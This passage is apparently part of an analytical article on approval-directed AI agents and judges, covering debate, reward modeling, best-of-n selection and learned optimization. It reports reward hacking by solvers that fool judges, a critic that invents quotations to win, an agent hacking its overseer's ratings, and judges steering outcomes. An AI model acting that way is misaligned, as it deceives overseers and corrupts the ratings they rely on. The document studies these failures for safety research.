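This shows that a developer can delegate many approvals to a judge whose standard involves no search over alternatives. But the system is meant to prevent harm, whereas Arthur also relies on Hugh's ratings to choose well. The system can approve a slow, wasteful command that harms nothing and stays within the user's request, much as the £310 flight passes a £350 budget.

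## Supplying rival options from outside the judge

Claude Code's judge would need information about alternatives to catch a wasteful command, but it wouldn't have to generate those alternatives. The agent, an opponent or the overseer's assistants can supply them. The judge then has less to do, but its verdict covers only the options it receives.

### Two proposals side by side

The simplest arrangement is to give the judge two proposals and ask which is better. A developer can use many such choices to train a reward model that scores proposals one at a time. Leike, Krueger and colleagues call the general approach "reward modeling", in which a system learns a reward function from interacting with the user and reinforcement learning then maximizes it.

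The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of proposals a and b, the probability that the judge prefers a is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1.1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 75%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible.

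For example, suppose managers prefer the £90 train to the £310 flight 90% of the time, and to an overnight coach 75% of the time. If the flight's score is 0, the train's must be 2.2 and the coach's 1.1. The formula then predicts that managers would prefer the coach to the flight 75% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. After training, the reward model can score the flight without receiving the train or the coach.

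The model learns an absolute rating from comparisons, but the rating has no fixed zero. Adding 5 to the score of every plan for one trip leaves the predicted choices between them unchanged, just as the best plan's value cancels out when an agent ranks its options. So the scores can rank the plans for a trip, but they don't show how good the best available plan is, and a threshold that suits one trip may not suit another. The model also can't learn from comparisons that nobody made. If every training pair consists of two flights, the data contain no evidence about how managers compare flights with trains.

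Comparing options can improve human judgment. Hsee's students valued the larger dictionary more only when they saw both. When a language model is the judge, its biases can distort the comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier findings that language model judges favour answers in a particular position, longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. A developer can check for position bias by asking again with the order reversed.

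In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of judging while training a model to solve competition-style maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. When the judge assessed one solution at a time, the solver eventually learned to fool it, so the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. When the judge chose between two solutions, this happened even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

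This is evidence against assuming that comparison makes a judge more reliable, but it may not apply to travel plans. Whether a maths solution is right doesn't depend on what other solutions exist, but a flight can fail the best-option test because there is a cheap train.

### Drawing many proposals

The travel software's outer loop picks the best of forty itineraries, an example of best-of-n selection. The judge can score each itinerary once, run a knockout tournament with 39 comparisons, or compare all 780 pairs.

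However the judge ranks them, the comparison covers only what the agent proposed. If each draft has probability p of containing a certain plan, the chance that at least one of n independent drafts contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With forty drafts per batch, a train that the software proposes in 5% of drafts will appear in 87% of batches, but a coach that it proposes in one draft per thousand will appear in only 4%. The coach might be the best plan on a strike day, but it will rarely be among the options the judge evaluates.

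The same formula applies to drafts that fool the judge. Suppose one draft in a hundred has a hidden flaw and looks better to the judge than any sound draft. The chance that such a draft wins is 33% with forty drafts and 87% with two hundred. Generating more drafts widens the search but also makes this mistake more likely.

Best-of-n also has a threshold version. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler describes a system that keeps generating outputs until a classifier accepts one as safe. If the classifier accepts one output in five, this takes five attempts on average. This is satisficing, because the system stops without checking whether the next output would have been better.

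### An opponent who names a better plan

Unlike sampling, which produces rivals without regard to the proposal's weaknesses, an opponent can look specifically for one that beats it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems against such an opponent. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and each agent tries to win.

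Their example is the question of where to go on vacation. One agent answers "Alaska", and a judge who hears only that can't easily tell whether there is a better answer. If an opponent then says "Bali", the judge only has to compare two places. If Alaska isn't the best destination, the opponent can win by naming a better one, so the first agent's best strategy is to name the best destination at the start.

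The opponent can refute the claim that nothing is clearly better than the £310 flight by naming the £90 train, just as one shorter tour refutes the claim that a tour is the shortest. The manager then only has to check that the train is running and compare the two prices.

The debate may have to continue because the rival option can also have a flaw. In the vacation example, the first agent replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the opponent answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first agent can't then switch to Hawaii, since that would concede that Alaska wasn't the best answer. The debate stays short because it follows one disputed line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice.

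Opponents can also supply look-ahead. A novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a champion program's move is good. But if two copies of the program play the game out from there, the novice can count the final score. Because both players are strong, the result of even one game is evidence about the move, though the novice hasn't worked out any of the replies.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how far this could extend a judge's abilities. They replace the human with a fast algorithm and assume that both debaters play perfectly. Working alone, the algorithm can answer questions in P. If one agent supplies a solution for it to check, it can answer questions in NP. If an opponent can reply, it can answer questions of the form "is there a plan x that no reply y defeats?" As the number of rounds grows, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions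 that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. One such question is whether a given tour is the shortest.

A weak judge can settle a large question by checking a small part of it. Suppose an agent claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The agent must also say how many are below 500,000, which fixes its count for the upper half. At least one of the two counts is wrong, and the opponent points to it. They then divide that half the same way. After about twenty divisions, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The debaters do all the counting, and the judge does only some arithmetic and one primality test.

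Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to answer every question in PSPACE. The proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies protocols in which the agent arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A network that saw six randomly chosen pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The liar had to name a digit at the start. Without that rule, accuracy was only 74.4%, because the liar could change its answer during the debate. An opponent of the travel plan should likewise have to name one particular alternative and defend it. But the pixels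 were always genuine, whereas an opponent who argues in words can cite a train that doesn't exist.

### How well judges do after a debate

Recent experiments show that real judges do much worse than the theory predicts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. Many started with false beliefs about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but it didn't improve when a single adviser argued for one of the statements.

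These judges ended up only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on the confident ones, raised post-debate accuracy to 65.3%. Among language models not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the other models showed no significant change.

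Elasky and colleagues suggest why the results vary. In their experiments, one model wrote a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged the solution. The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers. It also shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

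| Debater and judge | Change from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

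The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to show which of these differences mattered more.

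The puzzle results suggest that a critic can help a judge that can't solve the task itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, but its verdicts improved a lot when the critic pointed out an inconsistency or suggested another rule. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals left between 94% and 99% of the verdicts unchanged in these three pairs. On the programming problems, using two independent defenders and no critic didn't help as much as a debate, so the critic contributed more than extra computation.

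Kenton and colleagues tested debaters that learn from the judge's verdicts. They rewarded a critic for persuading the judge that the solver was wrong. With this critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers as the reward.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long criticisms. Against a weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Allowing the solver a rebuttal partly made up for the judge's weakness. Even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, the critic rarely did so late in training, because only objections were rewarded. An objection from such a critic is weak evidence until the judge has checked it.

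These experiments are about whether an answer is correct, so they show how well judges use an opponent's objections. None measured how often an opponent finds a better plan when several plans would be acceptable.

### An overseer with assistants

The opponent can also be one of several helpers working for the overseer. In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano describes a procedure with two learning systems, A and B:

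1. A proposes an action. Most of the time, the system simply carries it out.
2. Occasionally, B first has the chance to challenge the action. If B doesn't, the system carries it out and B receives 0.
3. If B challenges, the human operator reviews the action. She can call on more approval-directed agents to find and weigh possible faults. These agents follow the same procedure, except that their own actions are always open to challenge.
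4. The operator gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and gives B +1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate. The system then asks A for a new action.

B or another agent can suggest the train, so the operator doesn't have to think of it herself. But they will learn to do so only if she counts missing a much better plan as a fault. If she rewards only warnings about danger, the procedure will resemble Claude Code's judge and let wasteful plans through.

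The scores also affect what B reports. If B estimates that a challenge has probability q of succeeding, its expected score for challenging is q − (1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 50%. B will therefore not challenge a plan if it estimates a 40% chance that the operator would prefer another. The operator could lower the cutoff to 20% by giving +4 for a good challenge and −1 for a bad one, and would then hear about more of these cases but also have to review more mistaken challenges.

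Christiano worries that A may learn to propose actions that are ineffective but "criticism-proof". He once suggested passing the outputs of A and B through a slightly less intelligent filter. He dropped the idea because A and B might find ways to communicate with the filter, so its limited intelligence would not guarantee safety.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes approval-based amplification, which trains a model to maximize the approval of a human who can consult an earlier version of the model. The new version then helps the human judge the next one. Repeated indefinitely, this produces a tree in which each model is trained to win the approval of a human who consults another model trained the same way.

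These models might suggest plans that no human would have thought of. Hubinger worries that they might also suggest plans that merely sound convincing, and that the tree's behaviour is hard to guarantee because the models appear throughout it. He notes that one way to avoid this is for the human to first work out what she would have done, then rate the model's answer by how close it comes. In the limit, the tree then contains only humans. But she now has to produce her own plan for every verdict, so she loses the advantage of having others supply the alternatives.

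Irving and colleagues point out that amplification and debate handle long lists differently. If a human can only compare destinations in pairs, choosing the best of 1,000 by amplification takes about ten rounds of comparisons, each halving the list. In a debate, the opponent can immediately name the one destination that beats the proposal. This saves the human a lot of work, but only if the opponent finds that destination.

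### What an opponent's silence is worth

The manager can check the £90 train if an opponent names it. But an opponent may name nothing either because a thorough search found nothing or because they missed the train.

Let p be the probability, before the opponent replies, that a clearly better plan exists. Let d be the probability that the opponent would find and report one if it did. If the manager can recognize false reports, the probability that a better plan exists despite the opponent's silence is

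p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p is 50%. If the opponent reports 90% of the better plans that exist, silence reduces the probability to 9%. If it reports half of them, the probability is still 33%. If it reports 10%, the probability is 47%, so the manager learns almost nothing from silence.

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which silence is very informative. Two debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge can't. Each may reveal one pixel during the debate. If one debater lies about the colour of a pixel, the other can win by revealing it. Choosing not to reveal it is therefore an admission that the claim is true, because the opponent can certainly see the pixel and has every reason to expose a lie.

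The debater opposing a travel plan may not know that the overnight coach exists. Irving and colleagues say the debaters should be about equally capable, since a much stronger agent might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. They suggest using the same network for both, as Kenton and colleagues did with the solver and critic. This matches the debaters' abilities, but it may give them the same blind spots. If the network never thinks of coaches, neither the proposer nor the opponent will mention one, and adding ten more copies wouldn't help much.

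A developer can estimate d by planting proposals for which a better plan is known. For example, the firm could take past trips on which a cheap train was running, propose an expensive flight for each, and count how often the opponent named the train. Elasky and colleagues similarly recommend checking, before using a critic, whether it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge verifies its claims. Planted cases would probably overestimate d on unfamiliar trips, because they include only better plans that somebody has already found.

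### Search in the open

Each of these arrangements still requires a search over alternatives, but moves it from the judge to another part of the system. In best-of-n, the agent searches by sampling. In a debate, the opponent searches, and in Christiano's procedure, B or the operator's assistants can do it. If the searcher does this poorly and misses options such as the train, the judge will approve poor plans.

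The judge's own task does become easier. An approval predictor can predict Hugh's verdict from the flight, the opponent's train, and the opponent's argument. Irving and colleagues suggest training such a model to stand in for the human in most debates. They expect that it could be less capable than the debaters, because they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

They also say that the system can skip the debate after training and use an agent's first answer, in which case no opponent names a rival for that particular trip. If the training has worked, the agent proposes plans that an opponent couldn't easily beat. It does this either by drawing on what it absorbed from past searches or by searching internally before it answers. Skipping the debate saves computation, but it hides the search again.

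When a separate searcher lists the rival options, people can read the list, notice that it contains no coaches, and add one. They can also test the searcher separately, limit how long it runs, or replace it without retraining the judge. By contrast, finding a rival move inside a chess network took carefully selected puzzles and many changes to the network's activations. The overseer can also judge the search itself, as Christiano suggested on Arbital for chess programs.

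The judge can still search internally when an open search supplies the rivals. The test suggested for language models, which changes whether a train is available, works here too if the train isn't on the list of rivals. If the flight's score changes, the judge is taking unlisted options into account, though not necessarily by searching for them.

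## Whether a judge that searches pursues a goal of its own

The Sokoban network shows that training can produce a network that compares plans internally. Christiano designed Arthur to avoid pursuing goals, and an approval predictor that compares plans would not necessarily violate that design. It might search for cheap trips only to estimate what the manager will say about a flight, which is very different from choosing its ratings so that people end up taking cheap trips.

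### Predicting a planner by planning

To predict the manager, a machine can infer what she wants and plan towards the same goal. This takes less computation than simulating her brain, which isn't realistic. If she wants the employee to arrive rested without spending much, the machine can look for cheap, restful trips and compare the proposal with what it finds.

Christiano defends a version of this in *Learn policies or goals?* on Arbital. Critics had objected that goals are easier to learn than approval, because there is plenty of evidence about what people want, while ratings of individual decisions are expensive. Christiano imagines an agent that needs an alien overseer's approval. It can watch the aliens, infer what they value from their behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning), and help them get what they seem to want. It needs only enough ratings to confirm that the aliens approve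 of actions that lead to outcomes they want.

This answers the objection about data, but it also describes a predictor other critics fear, one that plans well but is mediocre at inferring aims. On an unfamiliar trip, it could find an excellent plan for an aim the manager doesn't have. One of these critics accepted that a very accurate predictor would be safe, so the danger comes from predictors that are only fairly accurate.

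In an online discussion of this worry, Christiano agreed that predicting a person's hard thinking probably requires some reasoning about consequences, and he saw some hope of getting such reasoning by training a model. Another participant argued that designers needn't build in planning by hand, just as they needn't build in special faculties for predicting the weather. A further reply was that if a model reasons badly, training can replace it with a similar model that predicts better, once some examples distinguish the two. But training may lack such examples, because a mistaken aim may give the same verdicts as the right one until an unusual case arises.

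Training is more likely to produce a planner if the tasks vary a lot. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate this with a simple model. They measure selection in bits, and each bit halves the set of candidate strategies. Training supplies P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on producing a network that can do x bits of searching on each task, and spreads the rest over N kinds of task. Each task then benefits from

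(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of selection. Suppose each bit of search costs 50 bits of training. With 20 kinds of trip, adding a bit of search takes 2.5 bits of tuning away from each kind, so stored rules of thumb work better. With 1,000 kinds, it takes away only 0.05 bits, so search works better.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and say many of its assumptions are questionable. For example, it assumes that each kind of task needs a completely different strategy, but most trips have a lot in common. They also expect that penalizing a network for slow calculations would favour stored rules over search.

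### A judge that outputs only a number

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar things for ones that score highly on an objective that the system explicitly represents. This definition depends on how the system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a good shape.

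A judge that outputs only a number can still meet this definition. One of the paper's examples is TreeQN, which estimates the value of an action by building a small tree of possible futures inside the network. That search looks ahead from the action, so a judge could count as an optimizer without considering any alternative to the proposed action.

Suppose the software proposes the £310 flight on an ordinary Tuesday, and the manager applies the best-option test with a margin of £50. The predictor generates some rival plans and finds the £90 train. It lowers its estimate of the chance of approval from 50% to 2%, outputs the new estimate and discards the train. This predictor is an optimizer by the definition, because it searched through trips for one that scored well on its internal model of what the manager wants.

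But the search affected the world only through the 2% score. The software receives that low score and tries its next draft. If all its drafts are flights, the employee still flies, even though the judge found a train. A human travel agent trying to save the firm money would have mentioned the train.

To steer people towards cheap trips, the judge would have to search over the ratings it could give, predict what the software would do after each one, and choose the rating with the best result. Searching over trips doesn't require this. A network that can search over trips might also learn to search over ratings, but that is a further step, and the case for concern needs an argument for it.

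How likely that step is depends on how general the planner is. In *context dependent consequentialism*, Gillen discusses this with another researcher, who thinks a trained system combines habits of thought that worked in training. On this view, the system wouldn't think of acquiring more computer chips if that never came up in training. Gillen describes a spectrum from memorizing plans to working them out as needed. A judge that can plan in any domain might start planning its own ratings, but this seems unlikely for one that has only learned to combine trains, flights and hotels.

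One could test for steering with a case in which the manager's verdict and the cheapest trip conflict. If the overnight coach costs £40, the strike day on which she overlooks it is such a case. A judge that finds the coach but only predicts her verdict should still give the flight a high rating. A low rating could mean that the judge is steering the software away from the flight, or that it overestimates how carefully she looks.

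The tester can tell these apart by changing what the software does after a low rating. Its next choice is the coach in one version and a £600 taxi in the other. The judge receives the software's list but the manager doesn't, so her opinion of the flight is the same in both versions. A judge that predicts her verdict, even badly, should therefore give the flight the same rating in both, whereas one that steers towards cheap travel would lower the rating only when the coach comes next.

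*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) summarizes a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that experiments like this can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and that the observer can see everything relevant. These conditions don't hold for real judges, so a judge that passes the test could still steer toward a goal of its own in other cases.

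### What the search is scored by

A judge that never steers can still do harm if its search uses the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and both objectives would produce the same behaviour in the training mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things would head skilfully for the wrong objects.

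Similarly, if the manager has nearly always approved the cheapest trip, the judge may learn to score plans by price alone. Suppose the software then proposes two hotel bookings, one £200 cheaper because it uses a false name. The judge wrongly rates the false booking highly. It also wrongly rates the honest booking low, because its search finds a cheaper plan.

In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano answers that an approval-directed agent treats the inferred aim as an approximation and can do something else if it predicts that the users would object to the results of following that aim. In this case almost anyone could predict the objection. But the answer holds only if the predictor checks the plans it finds against the manager's likely reaction, and a predictor that has learned to score plans by price doesn't do that.

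Hubinger and colleagues ultimately worry about systems that optimize for a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. In an interview with Filan, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define". So one can accept that a judge is an optimizer in their sense and still doubt that it has the kind of goal that could make it dangerous.

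### What a rating can affect

Goal-directedness can also be defined in terms of behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a decision is goal-directed towards a quantity to the extent that one can predict the decision by assuming it optimizes that quantity. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards a quantity it can't affect. So a judge whose ratings go into a log that nobody reads can't be pursuing cheap travel, however much it searches. Once the software acts on the ratings, the proof no longer rules this out.

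Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively, partly because goals can differ in fine detail, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another network couldn't predict from the raw weights which task each had learned. That is weak evidence about approval predictors, because researchers usually examine a network's activations rather than its weights, as they did for chess. The test with the coach and the taxi is useful even if nobody agrees on what a goal is, since it measures whether ratings depend on their own consequences.

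Ratings can also affect later ratings. Suppose Arthur learns from whatever someone eventually enters as Hugh's rating. He can either do nothing or hack Hugh, which would change how Hugh rates things. Christiano discussed a choice like this without giving numbers, so suppose the ratings are:

| Action | Rating if nobody hacks Hugh | Rating if Arthur hacks Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0 |
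| Hack | 0 | 1 |

A system that maximizes its next reward hacks because it gets 1 after a hack and only 0.9 for doing nothing. Arthur instead first estimates the probability p that he will hack Hugh, then calculates an expected rating of 0.9(1 − p) for doing nothing and p for hacking. He therefore hacks only if p is above about 47%, so his prediction comes true whether he expects to hack Hugh or to behave well.

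Christiano suggests defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened. Hugh would then always rate as his normal self, and doing nothing would get the higher rating. Christiano also suggests making each action too small to accomplish a whole takeover. These remedies concern where the ratings come from, and Arthur needs them even if his predictor does not search.

### What persists between verdicts

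*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) cites Cohen and Levesque's (1990) idea that an agent should keep a goal until it achieves the goal or recognizes that it is impossible. The judge stops considering the train as soon as it has a number for the flight, although nobody has taken the train and nothing prevents anyone from taking it. By this standard, the judge never had the goal of getting someone onto the train.

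However, the network's weights stay the same between verdicts. If they contain a preference for trains, all forty ratings in a batch will favour trains, even if the judge gives each rating with no memory of the others. A judge without memory can therefore be consistently biased in one direction. A plan that takes several verdicts, such as rating accurately for a month to win trust, is much harder for it to carry out unless its input shows what it did before.

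Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to make optimizers more likely, because a system that saves intermediate results has more time to compute. In 2019 they regarded networks that store information from one episode to the next as completely hypothetical. Developers can now create something similar by letting a language-model judge keep notes from earlier cases.

How the developer trains the system also matters. Lindner told Filan that MONA discourages multi-step schemes because it doesn't pass future rewards back to the current action. He added that the agent can still be rewarded, within a single step, for getting approval by bad means. Similarly, training a judge on each verdict separately gives it no reason to sacrifice accuracy now for a later gain, but doesn't guarantee that any particular verdict is honest.

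### Accuracy and results

The firm could train its judge in two ways. It could collect the manager's ratings of past trips and adjust the network to reduce its errors. Those trips are over, so the network's outputs can't change them, and training favours only accuracy. Or it could adjust the network according to the firm's travel spending the following month. Training would then reward the network for giving the flight a low rating, even if the manager would rate it higher, as long as the employee took the coach.

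Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks this difference is critical. In an approval-directed agent, training fits a predictor to ratings, and the agent does what the predictor recommends at each step. Nothing selects the agent's behaviour for earning more reward. Turner argues that maximization reliably produces agents that pursue useful subgoals, such as gaining influence, and that such agents are extremely unlikely to arise without it. So he expects errors in the predictor to make the agent less useful, but almost never to turn it against people.

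This argument is strong for a predictor that recognizes patterns, because a random error in one is unlikely to produce a clever plan. It is weaker if the predictor already contains a planner. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system able to reason about other people's planning can probably use the same machinery to plan for itself. Selecting for accuracy could then favour planning ability, and a small error in the objective could redirect that ability without destroying it.

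Some critics go further and imagine a planner that predicts correctly until an error would serve its own ends. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that systems trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity. Most of these arguments involve a subroutine that hijacks the imitator. One reply is that a learner considers many theories of a person's goals and soon drops any on which she is trying to take over the world, because she doesn't behave that way. A defender of the arguments answered that neural networks don't learn by carefully weighing every theory. The original reply also doesn't rule out a theory that makes the same predictions as the right one until some unusual opportunity comes up.

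Arthur isn't an imitator, though. An imitator does what it predicts a person would do, so it makes her unusual choices about as rarely as she does. Arthur's outer loop takes the action with the highest predicted rating, so it can find and take the rare action that the predictor overrates. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that the results can be very bad if an agent's reward differs even rarely from what its designers want. Someone could therefore accept Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitators and still consider Arthur dangerous.

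This strengthens the older objection that the loop still maximizes a score. The critic Rice quotes on this point added that approval-direction may have the same problems as maximization unless its defenders specify the mathematics the agent will use instead.

Turner later criticized agents that plan to get high scores from a grader, including approval-directed agents. He argued that such an agent learns to generate plans like studying how the grader works. Another researcher replied that every planner relies on some model to evaluate its plans, so any design needs a model that can detect when a plan would fool it. Turner's two positions are compatible, because his earlier one is about how training shapes the agent and this one is about what the agent's planning aims at. Together they suggest that an accurate, harmless predictor can still be part of a dangerous agent.

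### Approving the internal steps

Christiano's main reply to the worry about internal goals is that an agent can choose its internal steps by approval too. In his essay on Arbital, Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly, not because it helps Arthur predict Hugh. For example, Arthur would look up trains because Hugh approves of looking them up. Christiano argues that if Hugh is coherent, steps he rates highly add up to behaviour he would approve of, just as steps that maximize X add up to behaviour that maximizes X.

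Christiano thinks an agent whose internal steps also need Hugh's approval could work better than one that only maximizes his approval of its actions. Hugh will sometimes rate an action highly because he misunderstands it, and an agent that maximizes his ratings might find and take that action. If its internal steps also needed approval, the agent wouldn't try to exploit his mistakes, because Hugh wouldn't approve of searching for them.

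Much depends on whether Hugh's judgments are coherent. He might approve of sorting hotels by price, reading the cheapest hotel's terms and filling in the booking form, but still object to the resulting booking. Christiano said in a later discussion that this was his largest concern about the scheme. He thought building approved behaviour out of approved steps might be more brittle than building goal-directed behaviour out of goal-directed steps.

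Checking whether Hugh would approve of a step could also lead to an infinite regress, because the check takes further steps that would themselves need checking. Christiano answers that approval stops making sense for the smallest steps. A program moves data from one register to another because that is its next instruction. A goal-directed program doesn't check every instruction against its goal either. Both kinds of program can follow simple rules that a programmer or a learning process selected because they tend to work.

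This ends the regress, but it now matters where the rules come from. If training keeps whatever rules predict Hugh's ratings best, Hugh may not have approved any of them, and one of them could be a small search. Christiano accepts that the rules for goal-directed and approval-directed programs will often be the same. When he decides what a function should do next, he very often asks what he wants the end result to be. In these cases, he says, the difference is in how designers think about the whole system and which of its properties they try to preserve.

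The reply also requires steps that somebody can rate. Christiano gives the example of a function he wrote to choose between two methods for the next stage of a calculation. He could label some cases with the method he would choose and train a model to predict his choice. The steps inside a large network trained only on final ratings are much harder to label. Christiano originally concluded in his essay that searching through black-box systems for one that behaves well probably can't produce an approval-directed agent, partly because an agent that maximizes approval in tests need not do so elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximize their reproductive fitness. He later withdrew that conclusion and thought such training could probably work, but he still wanted to find a way to handle black boxes or learn what the obstacle was.

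So internal approval is a proposal for building a predictor, and offers little reassurance about one that has already learned to search in some other way. Christiano seems to recognize this. He says that whether internal goals can be avoided is probably the most important follow-up question, and guesses that the answer will depend on "how AI plays out".

### What would remain without the search

Suppose the firm replaced its judge with one that was just as accurate on past trips but never generated a rival plan. The outer loop would still pick whatever the new judge overrated. Arthur could still hack Hugh if the ratings came from a source Arthur could tamper with. The new judge might also have learned that the manager cares only about price, in which case it too would rate the false booking highly. Showing that the judge doesn't search would not answer these objections, because they apply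 to approval-directed agents in general.

The firm would no longer have to worry that a working planner could serve the wrong aim on an unfamiliar trip, or that the network might learn to apply the planner to its own ratings. The new judge also wouldn't mark down an honest booking after finding a dishonest one. But it could still learn to steer the software through its ratings, because it can look ahead to what the software will do after a high or low rating without considering any alternative to the flight. Turner's argument that training doesn't select for results would apply most strongly to this judge, provided that the firm trained it only on the manager's ratings and never on what happened after the judge gave its own.
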